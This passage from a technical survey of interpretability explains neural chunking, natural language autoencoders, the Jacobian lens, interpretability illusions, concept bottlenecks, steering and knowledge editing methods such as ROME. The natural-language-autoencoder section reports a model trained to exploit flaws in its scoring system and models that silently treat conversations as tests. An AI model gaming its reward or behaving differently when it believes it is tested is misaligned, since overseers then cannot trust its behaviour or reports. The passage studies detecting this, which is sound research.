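| The network uses the pattern | An intervention that changes the output as predicted, compared with equally large changes elsewhere |
| The pattern means the same thing in every context | The same intervention in many contexts and tasks, with a correct prediction for each |

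One claim can be true of a pattern when the next is false. Networks carry information that no later layer uses, so a pattern could track tennis perfectly and have no effect on the output. A network might also use the pattern to write a caption but not to count the people on the court.

### Chunks in neural activity

Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, apply the idea behind HCM to a network's hidden activity. They start from what they call the Reflection Hypothesis, which is that the activity of a well-trained network mirrors the regularities in its training data. If "cheese" keeps recurring in a text, some pattern of activity should recur with it. A chunk here consists of a group of units, their average activity and a limit on how far they may stray from that average. Wu and colleagues have three ways of finding chunks:

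| Method | When it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete sequence chunking | The network has few units | Rounds each unit's activity to a cluster number, then merges frequent neighbouring states |
| Population averaging | The network is large and someone can mark where the concept occurs | Averages the activity at those places and keeps the units that vary little |
| Unsupervised chunk discovery | The network is large and there are no labels | Learns a list of patterns so that each activation is close to one of them |

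Population averaging is easy to work through by hand. Suppose a layer has four units and "cheese" occurs three times:

| Occurrence | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Second | 1.0 | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Third | 1.1 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

With a tolerance of 0.15, unit 2 is excluded because it differs from its average by 0.8. The other three units form the chunk. Their squared deviations add up to at most 0.03, and dividing that by the four units in the layer gives a limit of 0.0075. A new activation of (1.05, −2.0, −0.45, 0.3) scores 0.00125, which is below the limit, so the method detects "cheese" regardless of unit 2's value. An activation of (0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.3) scores 0.36, which is above it, so the method does not detect "cheese". Wu and colleagues try 40 tolerances, from 2 down to about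 0.0003, and keep the one that best separates the word from everything else in the training text.

The first test of the hypothesis used recurrent networks with 12 hidden units, which learned to predict the next letter in sequences where ABCD appeared among runs of E. Discrete sequence chunking turned each state into a string of digits. A, B, C and D each had a single string, such as 221103343111 for A, and E had many. A table of these strings identified the current letter perfectly in test sequences.

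Another vocabulary, made up of CDAB, AB and ABCD, has the same letters in different contexts. For example, CD ends the word ABCD but comes before AB in CDAB. Over 10 runs, trained networks had more distinct states than untrained ones, and Wu and colleagues infer that training creates separate states for the same letters in different contexts. This helps the network predict, but it also means there may be no single pattern to read as "CD".

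In a larger test, Wu and colleagues used Llama 3 8B, a language model with 32 layers. They extracted chunks for "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" from one passage about cheesecake and looked for them in another. The chunks detected their words with few false alarms throughout the network, and did better than individual features from a ready-made sparse autoencoder. The comparison favors population averaging, which can select any number of units using labels for the word it has to detect, whereas the autoencoder found its features without labels. The method also worked on three models with different designs, with the 100 most frequent English words as targets. It did worse on prepositions than on words with specific meanings. The researchers suspect that a network has several patterns for a preposition, and that averaging blurs them together.

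Detecting a word is an easy test, because every token enters a language model as a fixed vector and some trace of "cheese" is likely to survive in later layers. Wu and colleagues therefore also looked for a plot. They extracted chunks from 20 stories in which someone goes to a place that sells food, buys some, eats it and reacts, with 13 other stories as controls. They then tested the chunks on 18 new stories with this plot and 15 new controls. The chunks were active at the ends of sentences in the stories with the plot but not in the controls. One of the controls is about microwaving leftovers and eating them on the couch, so the chunks might be responding to shops and purchases instead of the order of events.

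Unsupervised discovery learned 2,000 patterns for each layer from Jane Austen's *Emma*. Some matched parts of speech, such as possessive nouns. In the tenth layer, the average cosine between an activation and its closest pattern was about 0.5. A pattern at that angle accounts for only a quarter of the activation's squared length, so it leaves most of the activation uninterpreted.

### Inserting a chunk

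Wu and colleagues test whether a network uses its chunks by inserting them, which they call grafting. In the small networks, they replaced the hidden state with the state for A, B or C and supplied B, C or D, respectively, as the next input. The networks then predicted C, D or E, as expected if they were using the inserted state.

Grafting also let a network reuse part of a word. Wu and colleagues trained two identical networks on the words ABCD, GHI and JKLMN, and then on sequences containing ABCDLMN. At each D, they replaced one network's state with the state it normally had when K followed J, so that it predicted L instead of E. This network predicted the new sequences more accurately than the other one. Changing only the input letter didn't help. The experimenters had to choose which stored piece to insert and when.

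*Concept-guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* grafts a concept into Llama by setting the units of its chunk to their average values at one position in the prompt and leaving the other units alone. In an example from the paper's slides, the prompt was "Hello, how are you doing?" Without grafting, the model introduced itself as a young law student. With the "cake" chunk grafted, it wrote about whether cakes are sweet, and with the "cheese" chunk, it wrote about the best part of the cheese. The slides report that grafting works for many concepts and types of question in tests with a sample of 100, which is less precise than a success rate. Setting a chunk's units to zero could have the opposite effect, making the model avoid a word that the prompt invited.

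These results show that the chunks can affect the output. They are weaker evidence that Llama uses the chunks to represent the concept of cheese, because a pattern that only made the word "cheese" more likely would produce the same text. A better test would be to insert one concept and check whether the output changes in ways other than naming it.

### Turning activations into sentences

Natural language autoencoders replace the list of patterns with ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build each one from two copies of the language model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation vector and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and has to reproduce the vector. Training rewards the verbaliser when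 the reconstruction is close. The quality measure is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 0 is equivalent to always guessing the mean activation, and a score of 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The evaluated autoencoders, for three of Anthropic's Claude models, scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made this less likely by first training both copies on summaries of the text that precedes each activation. To check for a code, they paraphrased finished descriptions, shuffled their bullet points, or translated them into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information lies in what the sentences mean.

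The verbaliser's sentences can be false even when the reconstruction is good. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source the text doesn't mention, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. The wrong name may help the reconstructor because it points towards Korean history. On average, deleting a true statement harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual statement was true. Broad themes were right more often than details, and statements were more likely to be right if they recurred at neighbouring positions. The reconstructions improved over training, but the rate of false statements stayed roughly the same.

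To test whether the model uses the information in a description, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and would normally have ended the second with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, changed related words too, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation changed the rhyme about half the time, mostly to "mouse" or "house".

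Like the cheese graft, this edit inserts words that then appear in the output. Another edit changed which numbers the model chose. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the prompt also contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, odd answers became more common, and more so than with a random vector. Making the word "penalty" more likely would not explain a switch from even numbers to odd ones.

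A reading is harder to check when it concerns something absent from the model's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether a model treats a conversation as a test when its output doesn't mention one. They generated descriptions at 50 positions in each conversation and flagged the conversation if any description referred to a test. They flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing tests. They flagged more than 5 per cent of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model's output never mentioned being tested. The rate rose when they steered the model towards a representation of being tested and fell when they steered it away. More realistic prompts gave equal or lower rates. These results support comparing rates between conditions, but a rate of 20 per cent doesn't mean the model is 20 per cent confident that it is being tested.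 In a test involving blackmail, the model's own text showed more awareness of being tested than the descriptions did, apparently because the 50 positions often missed the relevant passage.

The verbaliser is also a language model, so its descriptions may include knowledge of its own. In one trial, automated investigators examined a model that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Using the descriptions, the investigators could discover this motive without seeing the training data. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the same model, so it already contained the relevant knowledge. The scoring system never appeared in descriptions from verbalisers for a later layer, which is some evidence that the descriptions depended on the activation the verbaliser received.

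Each description covers the whole activation at one position. If the model plans to use "rabbit" again in another poem, the verbaliser generates a new description. There is no stored entry for "rabbit" that a person could look up or change.

### Words that a model is ready to produce

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, do have a fixed entry for each concept, as long as the concept is a single token. Their Jacobian lens measures how a small change in an activation would alter the words that the model produces, either immediately or later on. This effect depends on the text, so they average it over 1,000 texts:

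J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activation at one layer and position, and h_final is the last layer's activation at the same position or a later one. Combining J with the matrix that converts final activations into token scores gives one vector per token. If h has a large inner product with the "spider" vector, the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce "spider" at some point. The method doesn't require labels or training a second network.

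Gurnee and colleagues check a reading by swapping the strengths of two words in an activation and leaving the rest unchanged. If the vectors for "spider" and "ant" were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), an activation of (3, 0.5, 2) would become (0.5, 3, 2). Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, but after the swap it gave 6. Neither animal's name appears in the prompt or the answer, so this is a kind of test that the cheese graft lacked. On a set of 50 two-step questions, swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

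Swaps of the hidden step took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the "spider" vector already contains a little of "8", because swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should then take effect at the same depth.

They also derived vectors for the hidden concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept. They split each vector into a part that a few lens vectors can express and a remainder. The expressible part held only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, yet swapping it gave the predicted answer on 61 per cent of 90 questions, compared with 28 per cent for swapping the remainder. When they held the concept's lens components at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell to 6 per cent. The model's answers in this kind of reasoning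 therefore depend largely on the readable part of a concept. But the lens accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the model's activations, so it leaves most of what the model represents undescribed.

### One vector with two readers

A vector that affects the output might still lack a single meaning. One of the CLIP features described earlier was active on swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. A network could have a vector like this and two later circuits that read it, one that uses it to predict water in outdoor scenes and another that uses it to predict a billiard table in indoor scenes. Someone who studied only outdoor pictures would label the vector "water", and every intervention would confirm the label. But the same intervention would produce billiard balls indoors, and the label "billiards" would fail outdoors. "Water or billiards" is true, but it doesn't predict what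 an intervention will do until the person has found both circuits and worked out what activates each of them, at which point the inspection is no longer local.

Several readers can use the same vector without causing a problem. In a symbolic system, one rule may use "Red" to stop a car and another to pick a ripe tomato, and the label still works because both rules depend on the object's colour. Problems arise only when readers treat the same vector as standing for different things.

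Gurnee and colleagues tested this by replacing the vector for "France" with the one for "China" on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The model answered each as if it were about China. They then tried 16 such functions, four each for countries, months, animals and number words. The swap gave the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Countries worked best and number words worst, perhaps because the model handles small numbers in some other way or because the lens has the wrong vectors for them. Most failures occurred where the original concept's vector had been only weakly active. So several functions can use the same vector, but a swap that works for one may fail for another.

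A further experiment used eight short passages in different languages. With a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whatever the task was. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped it for "French". The model now said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into it. The swap affected only the tasks that required the model to name the language or reason from it, even though the lens had correctly shown "Spanish" in every task.

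A missing reading can be equally misleading. When the model continued text with a fixed line width, it broke the lines in the right places, although no character counts appeared in the lens. The counts did appear when Gurnee and colleagues asked the model how long a line was. The model had been tracking line length in a form that the lens doesn't show.

### Readings that pass the wrong test

Researchers use the term "interpretability illusion" for an interpretation that looks convincing but is wrong. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes one in an early language model. Within one collection of texts, the sentences that most strongly activated a given unit often shared an obvious theme, but in another collection they shared a different one. The strongest examples show only a small part of a unit's range, and which part depends on the texts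 searched.

Interventions can also mislead, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda explain in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). Suppose a network has one unit that is 1 for red pictures and −1 for blue ones, but later layers ignore it. A second unit is 0 for both colours, but would make the network answer "red" if it rose to 1. Someone tests the direction (1, 1) by taking a blue picture, at (−1, 0), and moving it along that direction until its inner product with (1, 1) matches that of a red picture, at (1, 0). That inner product is 1, so the blue picture ends up at (0, 1). The network answers "red", and the direction seems to carry colour. But the network never used either unit to tell the colours apart, and the intervention has activated a normally dormant pathway. Copying both units from the red picture exposes the error, because it gives (1, 0) and leaves the answer unchanged.

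Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that, under this definition, even explanations most researchers would want to accept can count as illusions. They attributed the cases Makelov and colleagues observed to how that team trained and evaluated its interventions. The example with two units shows that the problem can occur, so the dispute is about how often it does in practice. Gurnee and colleagues' later experiments partly guard against it by comparing the effects of different parts of a vector and holding one part fixed while changing another.

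Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, repeated some of those experiments with two collaborators on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He reports the results in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Swapping the hidden step in two-step questions seemed to work, but swapping the answer's own vector always worked better. The vector for "France", for example, may have changed the answer only because it resembles the one for "Paris". Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy to require two steps. Tests with several languages and misspelled words succeeded, but tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because the model was weaker. Nanda accepts the central finding that models store intermediate results in a form the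 lens can partly read, but he expects many false positives and recommends using the lens to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them.

Another problem is that features can score as interpretable even when the network has learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. An automated procedure for labelling and scoring features rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models, probably because the text already has structure. "Cheese" enters even a random network as the same vector every time, so a feature can respond to that word alone. Heap and colleagues recommend using random networks as a routine baseline, together with measures of how abstract a feature is.

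Wu and colleagues compared their trained recurrent networks with untrained ones. The untrained networks also had recurring chunks, though fewer, so finding chunks doesn't by itself show that a network has learned anything. They don't report this comparison for Llama, and a random network might also have a chunk that detects "cheese". A random network could not reproduce the swap from spider to ant, because it has learned nothing about animals and can't give the correct number of legs for either one.

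## Editing a single concept and what follows from the edit

The swap from spider to ant changed one answer but did not change the model itself. An edit should last, and anything that depends on the edited fact should change with it. A symbolic database makes such edits easy. Suppose it stores the entry CityOf(Eiffel Tower, Paris), along with each city's country and each country's language and currency, and derives everything else by rules. To move the tower to Rome, we only need to change that entry.

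| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Which city is the Eiffel Tower in? | Paris | Rome |
| What is the main language there? | French | Italian |
| What is the local currency? | euro | euro |
| Which other landmark is in the same city? | the Louvre | the Colosseum |
| Which city is the Louvre in? | Paris | Paris |
| What is the tower made of? | iron | iron |

The same questions can test an edit to a learned model in three ways. The edit succeeds if the model places the tower in Rome however the question is worded. It is specific if the Louvre stays in Paris and the tower stays iron. It propagates if the answers about language and landmarks change to fit Rome. The currency question can't show propagation, because France and Italy both use the euro and an unedited model would get it right too. It can still reveal damage, for example if the edited model answers "lira".

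One change is enough only because the database stores the city once. If someone had also entered "language near the Eiffel Tower: French" by hand, that entry would now be wrong. A network may store many such facts separately, and nobody has a list of them.

### Correcting a concept in a bottleneck

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a network in two parts. The first part, g, predicts a list of labelled concepts from an input x. The second part, f, sees only that list and predicts the answer:

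ŷ = f(g(x))

A person can overwrite any concept in the list and run f again. Suppose a model predicts the local language from a photograph, using four concepts that are each 0 or 1. Its score for French is 3 × Paris + French signs, and its score for Italian is 3 × Rome + Italian signs. For a picture of the tower, Paris and French signs are both 1, so French wins 4 to 0. Setting Rome to 1 and Paris to 0 makes Italian win 3 to 1. If the person sets Rome to 1 but leaves Paris at 1, French still wins, 4 to 3. A correction therefore affects everything f computes, but it doesn't update the other concepts in the list.

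Koh and colleagues described photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, such as "red wing" and "black wing". They corrected related concepts together, so one answer about wing colour set all the wing-colour concepts. Their other task was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, using 10 concepts such as bone spurs. Correcting two of these concepts reduced the typical error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

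Corrections work less well if training lets the concepts diverge from their labels. When Koh and colleagues trained both parts of the x-ray model together and gave the concept labels very little weight, correcting the concepts made the grades slightly worse. Training f separately on the true concept values made corrections more effective, but before any corrections this version had an error rate of 24.0 per cent on birds, compared with 19.9 per cent for joint training and 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network. A direct connection from the input to the answer could make up for missing concepts, but f could then derive "Paris" from the pixels despite the correction.

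Later work has made corrections more efficient. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that carefully choosing which concepts to correct could reduce error to less than a tenth of the baseline's with the same number of corrections. Vemuri (2026), in *Learning Through Concepts*, arranges concepts from general to specific and corrects more general ones when the mistake is more serious.

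In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), strengthening every concept labelled as present in an image fixed 41 per cent of the model's errors on ImageNet but changed 2.7 per cent of its correct answers. On bird images, it fixed 61 per cent and changed 9.9 per cent. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a written caption as the bottleneck. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the classes that the model most often got wrong. However, the added concept was the one most typical of the correct class, so choosing it required knowing the answer.

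Each of these corrections applies to only one input. The next photograph of the tower goes through g as before, and the model will probably place the tower in Paris. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) addresses this by adding a memory of past corrections.

### Steering with a feature direction

Steering doesn't require a model with a built-in bottleneck. It adds a multiple of a feature's direction d to an activation h while the model runs:

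h′ = h + αd

Adding a "Rome" direction with a large enough α might make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome for as long as the addition continues. But the formula isn't specific to the tower, so the same addition would also push the Louvre towards Rome. Removing a "Paris" direction would have a similar problem.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, include a given concept in their responses. The comparison used 500 concepts and ordinary instructions unrelated to those concepts. Another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is their harmonic mean, so ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, and a zero on any rating gives zero.

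| Method | What it does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks for the concept in words | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of additional weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns a direction from labelled examples | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Uses a ready-made feature with a matching label | 0.165 |

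With every steering method, a larger α made the model follow its instructions less well, so there was a trade-off between success and specificity. Wu, Arora and colleagues attribute some of the autoencoder's poor score to its automatically generated labels, which tend to describe individual words. When they chose features using labelled examples instead, the score for detecting concepts rose from 0.70 to 0.92 (guessing would give 0.5), but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. A feature that reliably detects a concept is therefore not always good for producing it.

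In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that this comparison was unfair to autoencoders. When they selected and labelled features with their own supervised procedure, steering came close to LoRA's reference score, although LoRA itself scored well below prompting in the original comparison.

*AxBench* tests whether a concept appears in a response, but not whether the response also reflects what follows from that concept. Replacing a concept may produce those consequences more reliably than adding one. Swapping "France" for "China" changed several related answers at once, although such swaps often failed. Like these swaps, concept grafting and swaps of abstract roles change activations only temporarily.

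### Rewriting a stored fact

A lasting edit has to change the weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, retrieves a fact. Using a method called causal tracing, they ran the model on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. They then added noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely, and restored the original activations one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Over 1,000 facts, the noise reduced the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at the subject's last token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, which process each position separately, contributed more than attention did.

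Meng and colleagues' editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats a weight matrix W in one of these layers as a memory. If the matrix receives a key k that represents the subject, it returns a value v that contains facts about it, so Wk ≈ v. For the tower, ROME averages the key over 50 short random openings followed by the words "Eiffel Tower". It then searches for a new value v\* that makes the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", while keeping its predictions after "The Eiffel Tower is a" roughly the same. The new matrix is

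Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here k\* is the tower's key, and C is the sum of kkᵀ over keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, so it records the directions in which other subjects' keys lie. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by the same vector, scaled by (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk divided by (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*.

Suppose the value (1, 0) means Paris and (0, 1) means Rome, and all three landmarks below start at (1, 0).

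| Subject | Key | Value after the edit, ignoring C | Value after the edit, using C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Louvre | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Arc de Triomphe | (0.3, 0, 0.95) | (0.7, 0.3) | (1, 0) |

Without C, the edit also shifts the stored location of the Arc de Triomphe 30 per cent of the way to Rome, because its key overlaps with the tower's. If C is computed from just these three keys, C⁻¹k\* is (1, 0, −0.316), which has an inner product of 0 with the other two keys, so the edit leaves both of those landmarks' locations unchanged. Smolensky's exact reading vectors removed crosstalk between overlapping roles in the same way. A real layer stores facts about far more subjects than it has dimensions, so the formula can only minimise the total disturbance to the other subjects.

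Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of deliberately false statements. Across 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, the false answer became more probable than the true one for almost all direct prompts and 96.4 per cent of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable in 75.4 per cent of cases, down from 78.1 per cent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning did equally well on direct prompts, but left the true answer more probable in only 40.4 per cent of cases for similar subjects.

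ROME passes the tests of success and specificity by these measures, but it is weaker on propagation. Meng and colleagues note that the edits work in one direction, so a model edited to place the tower in Rome needs a separate edit before it will list the tower as a landmark of Rome. Some consequences did follow from edits, but not reliably. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated claims that suit a doctor but don't follow from the edit, such as that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine.

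### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, causal tracing results barely predicted how well edits worked. ROME's success had seemed to confirm that tracing finds where facts are stored. If a fact's location matters for editing, edits should work best in the layers where tracing finds it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts. In layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

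This may partly be because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same result with other editing methods, measures and models. When they changed the editing task to resemble tracing more closely, tracing did predict success to some extent, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

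One possible explanation is that every layer adds to the same vector, so a strong new contribution from one layer can outweigh an old fact stored in another. The old fact would then still be in the network, and a question that retrieved it in another way could still produce the answer "Paris". A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the editor has found the stored concept.

### Consequences that don't follow

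In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built RippleEdits, which tests whether an edit propagates to related facts. They considered only successful edits and only questions whose original answers the model had known. The table applies four of their six criteria to the tower and gives ROME's average accuracy on GPT-2 XL.

| Criterion | Example for the tower | Accuracy |
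|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | It is now in Italy | 26.5% |
| Combining the edit with facts about the new city | The main language around it is Italian | 37.9% |
| Reaching the edit through another subject | The landmark named after Gustave Eiffel is in Rome | 37.7% |
| Leaving the subject's other facts alone | It is still made of iron | 37.6% |

The last row shows a failure of specificity, which CounterFact could miss because it tests other subjects rather than other facts about the same subject. The edits usually carried over to alternative names, such as "La Tour Eiffel", with at least 86.8 per cent accuracy in every setting.

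Popular subjects were particularly difficult to edit. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8 per cent on logical generalisation for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones, perhaps because a model stores more facts that depend on popular subjects. When edits failed to propagate, the model usually didn't give the old answer. In a sample of 200 failures with LLaMA, an early open model, it gave the old answer in 20.5 per cent of cases, a non-answer such as "unknown" in 45 per cent, and another wrong or irrelevant answer in the rest.

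Cohen and colleagues also tried stating the changed fact in the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that", instead of editing the weights. On popular subjects, LLaMA then scored 57.2 per cent on logical generalisation, compared with 22.0 per cent after a ROME edit, and 78.0 per cent on leaving other facts unchanged, compared with 20.6 per cent. So the model could often work out the consequences of a changed fact when the fact was in the prompt, but much less often when ROME had written it into the weights.

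These models are several years old, and there is little newer evidence on propagation. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied RippleEdits to LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Correcting the editing method made many more edits succeed. But on facts that both the original and corrected methods had edited successfully, logical generalisation was unchanged at 33 per cent for LLaDA and 50 per cent for Dream. This comparison included only nine facts for LLaDA and eight for Dream.

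### Realistic questions and repeated edits

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out that many evaluations make editing look more successful than it is, because they feed the model the correct answer word by word and check only whether it predicts the next word. These evaluations also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, so an edited model that wrote "Rome, near the Louvre in Paris" would pass. Yang and colleagues instead let the models write freely and had another language model judge the result. On questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had originally got wrong, six editing methods succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 96 per cent in earlier evaluations. ROME succeeded 58.5 per cent of the time.

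They then made 1,000 edits in a row. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B edited with a refined version of ROME. MEMIT extends ROME to edit many facts at once, while GRACE and WISE store edits in added modules.

| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | After 1,000 edits, realistic test | Unrelated answers kept after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 56.0% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
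| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 100% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% | 10.4% |

GRACE has perfect specificity but hardly ever produces the new answers, and specificity means little unless the edit succeeds. With MEMIT, later edits also erased earlier ones. When Yang and colleagues made 100 edits in five batches, the first batch performed well, but its performance declined sharply as they added the others.

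The best results from 2026 address this accumulated damage. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace it to a weight matrix's dominant singular directions, the directions in which the matrix has its strongest effects. Repeated edits gradually disrupt these directions, and the model's general abilities decline at the same time. Their method, REVIVE, protects the directions, and they report that it makes edits more successful and substantially preserves general abilities through as many as 20,000 edits. Making all the edits together also helps, but it requires knowing them in advance. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), this approach still worked with 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, while leading sequential methods did far worse.

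Preventing damage doesn't make a model derive "Italian" from "Rome". An editor could add each consequence by hand, but several edits to the same subject can interfere with each other. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) introduces RoSE, a method for this case. On Llama 3.1 8B, its overall score was 67.3 per cent after 20 successive edits and 59.2 per cent after 40. A tower with hundreds of known facts would need more than 40 edits.

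Standard checks can also miss serious damage. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, reports that three of five combinations of model and method fell to guessing level on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after 1,000 edits, even though every edit succeeded and the usual test of specificity showed no problem. In other cases, the model's accuracy hardly changed, but it became worse at choosing between its own answer and a retrieved document, even on unedited facts. Among the quarter of these choices the model was most confident about, the error rate rose from 21.7 to 34.2 per cent.

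### Which edits behave like editing a symbol

Correcting a concept in a concept bottleneck model comes closest to editing a database entry, as long as the model's concepts match their labels and the input affects the answer only through those concepts. Everything that f computes must then use the corrected value, just as every rule in the database uses the same entry for the tower's city. But the correction affects only the outputs that f was built to produce, related concepts need correcting too, and the change normally lasts for one prediction.

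Steering's main weakness is specificity, because it adds a concept regardless of the subject. ROME's key limits the change to one subject, and a single edit usually succeeds, but it carries over poorly to facts that follow from it and often damages other facts about the subject. Many successive edits can also reduce success and specificity. The methods from 2026 lessen this damage, but they have not been shown to carry an edit through to its consequences.

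Stating the new fact in the prompt propagates the change better than editing with ROME does, but only while the statement remains in the prompt. An editable store outside the network could supply the statement every time. The lasting edit would then be to an ordinary symbolic record rather than to a learned concept.

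## Symbolic reasoning that arises inside trained networks

Editing changes what a model has stored about a particular thing, such as the Eiffel Tower. A rule has to work even for things about which the model has stored nothing. Consider three groups of word fragments, the last of them incomplete:

| Group | First item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | iac | ilege | iac |
| 2 | ptest | yi | ptest |
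| 3 | ks | ixe | ? |

Someone who notices the ABA pattern will answer "ks". A and B are variables that any fragment can fill. If the first two groups were "ilege iac iac" and "yi ptest ptest", the pattern would be ABB and the answer "ixe". Knowing what usually follows "ks" or "ixe" doesn't help, because the fragments are random. HVM's variables would not help either, since they cover only familiar chunks. In 1999, Marcus and colleagues used such patterns to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants.

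In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) built 2,000 such prompts from random tokens. Llama-3.1 70B, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, completed 95 per cent of them correctly. The model has no built-in A or B, so the researchers looked for the components that supply them.

### From tokens to variables and back

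An attention head forms a query vector at one position and a key vector at each earlier position. The better a key matches the query, the more the head copies from that position's value vector. Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of head solve the task in turn:

| Kind of head | Layers | Attention runs from | Attention runs to | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Early | The third item of a complete group | The earlier item that matches it | The variable, A or B |
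| Symbolic induction | Middle | The end of the prompt | The third items of the complete groups | The variable that should come next |
| Retrieval | Late | The end of the prompt | The item in the last group that fills that variable | The token itself |

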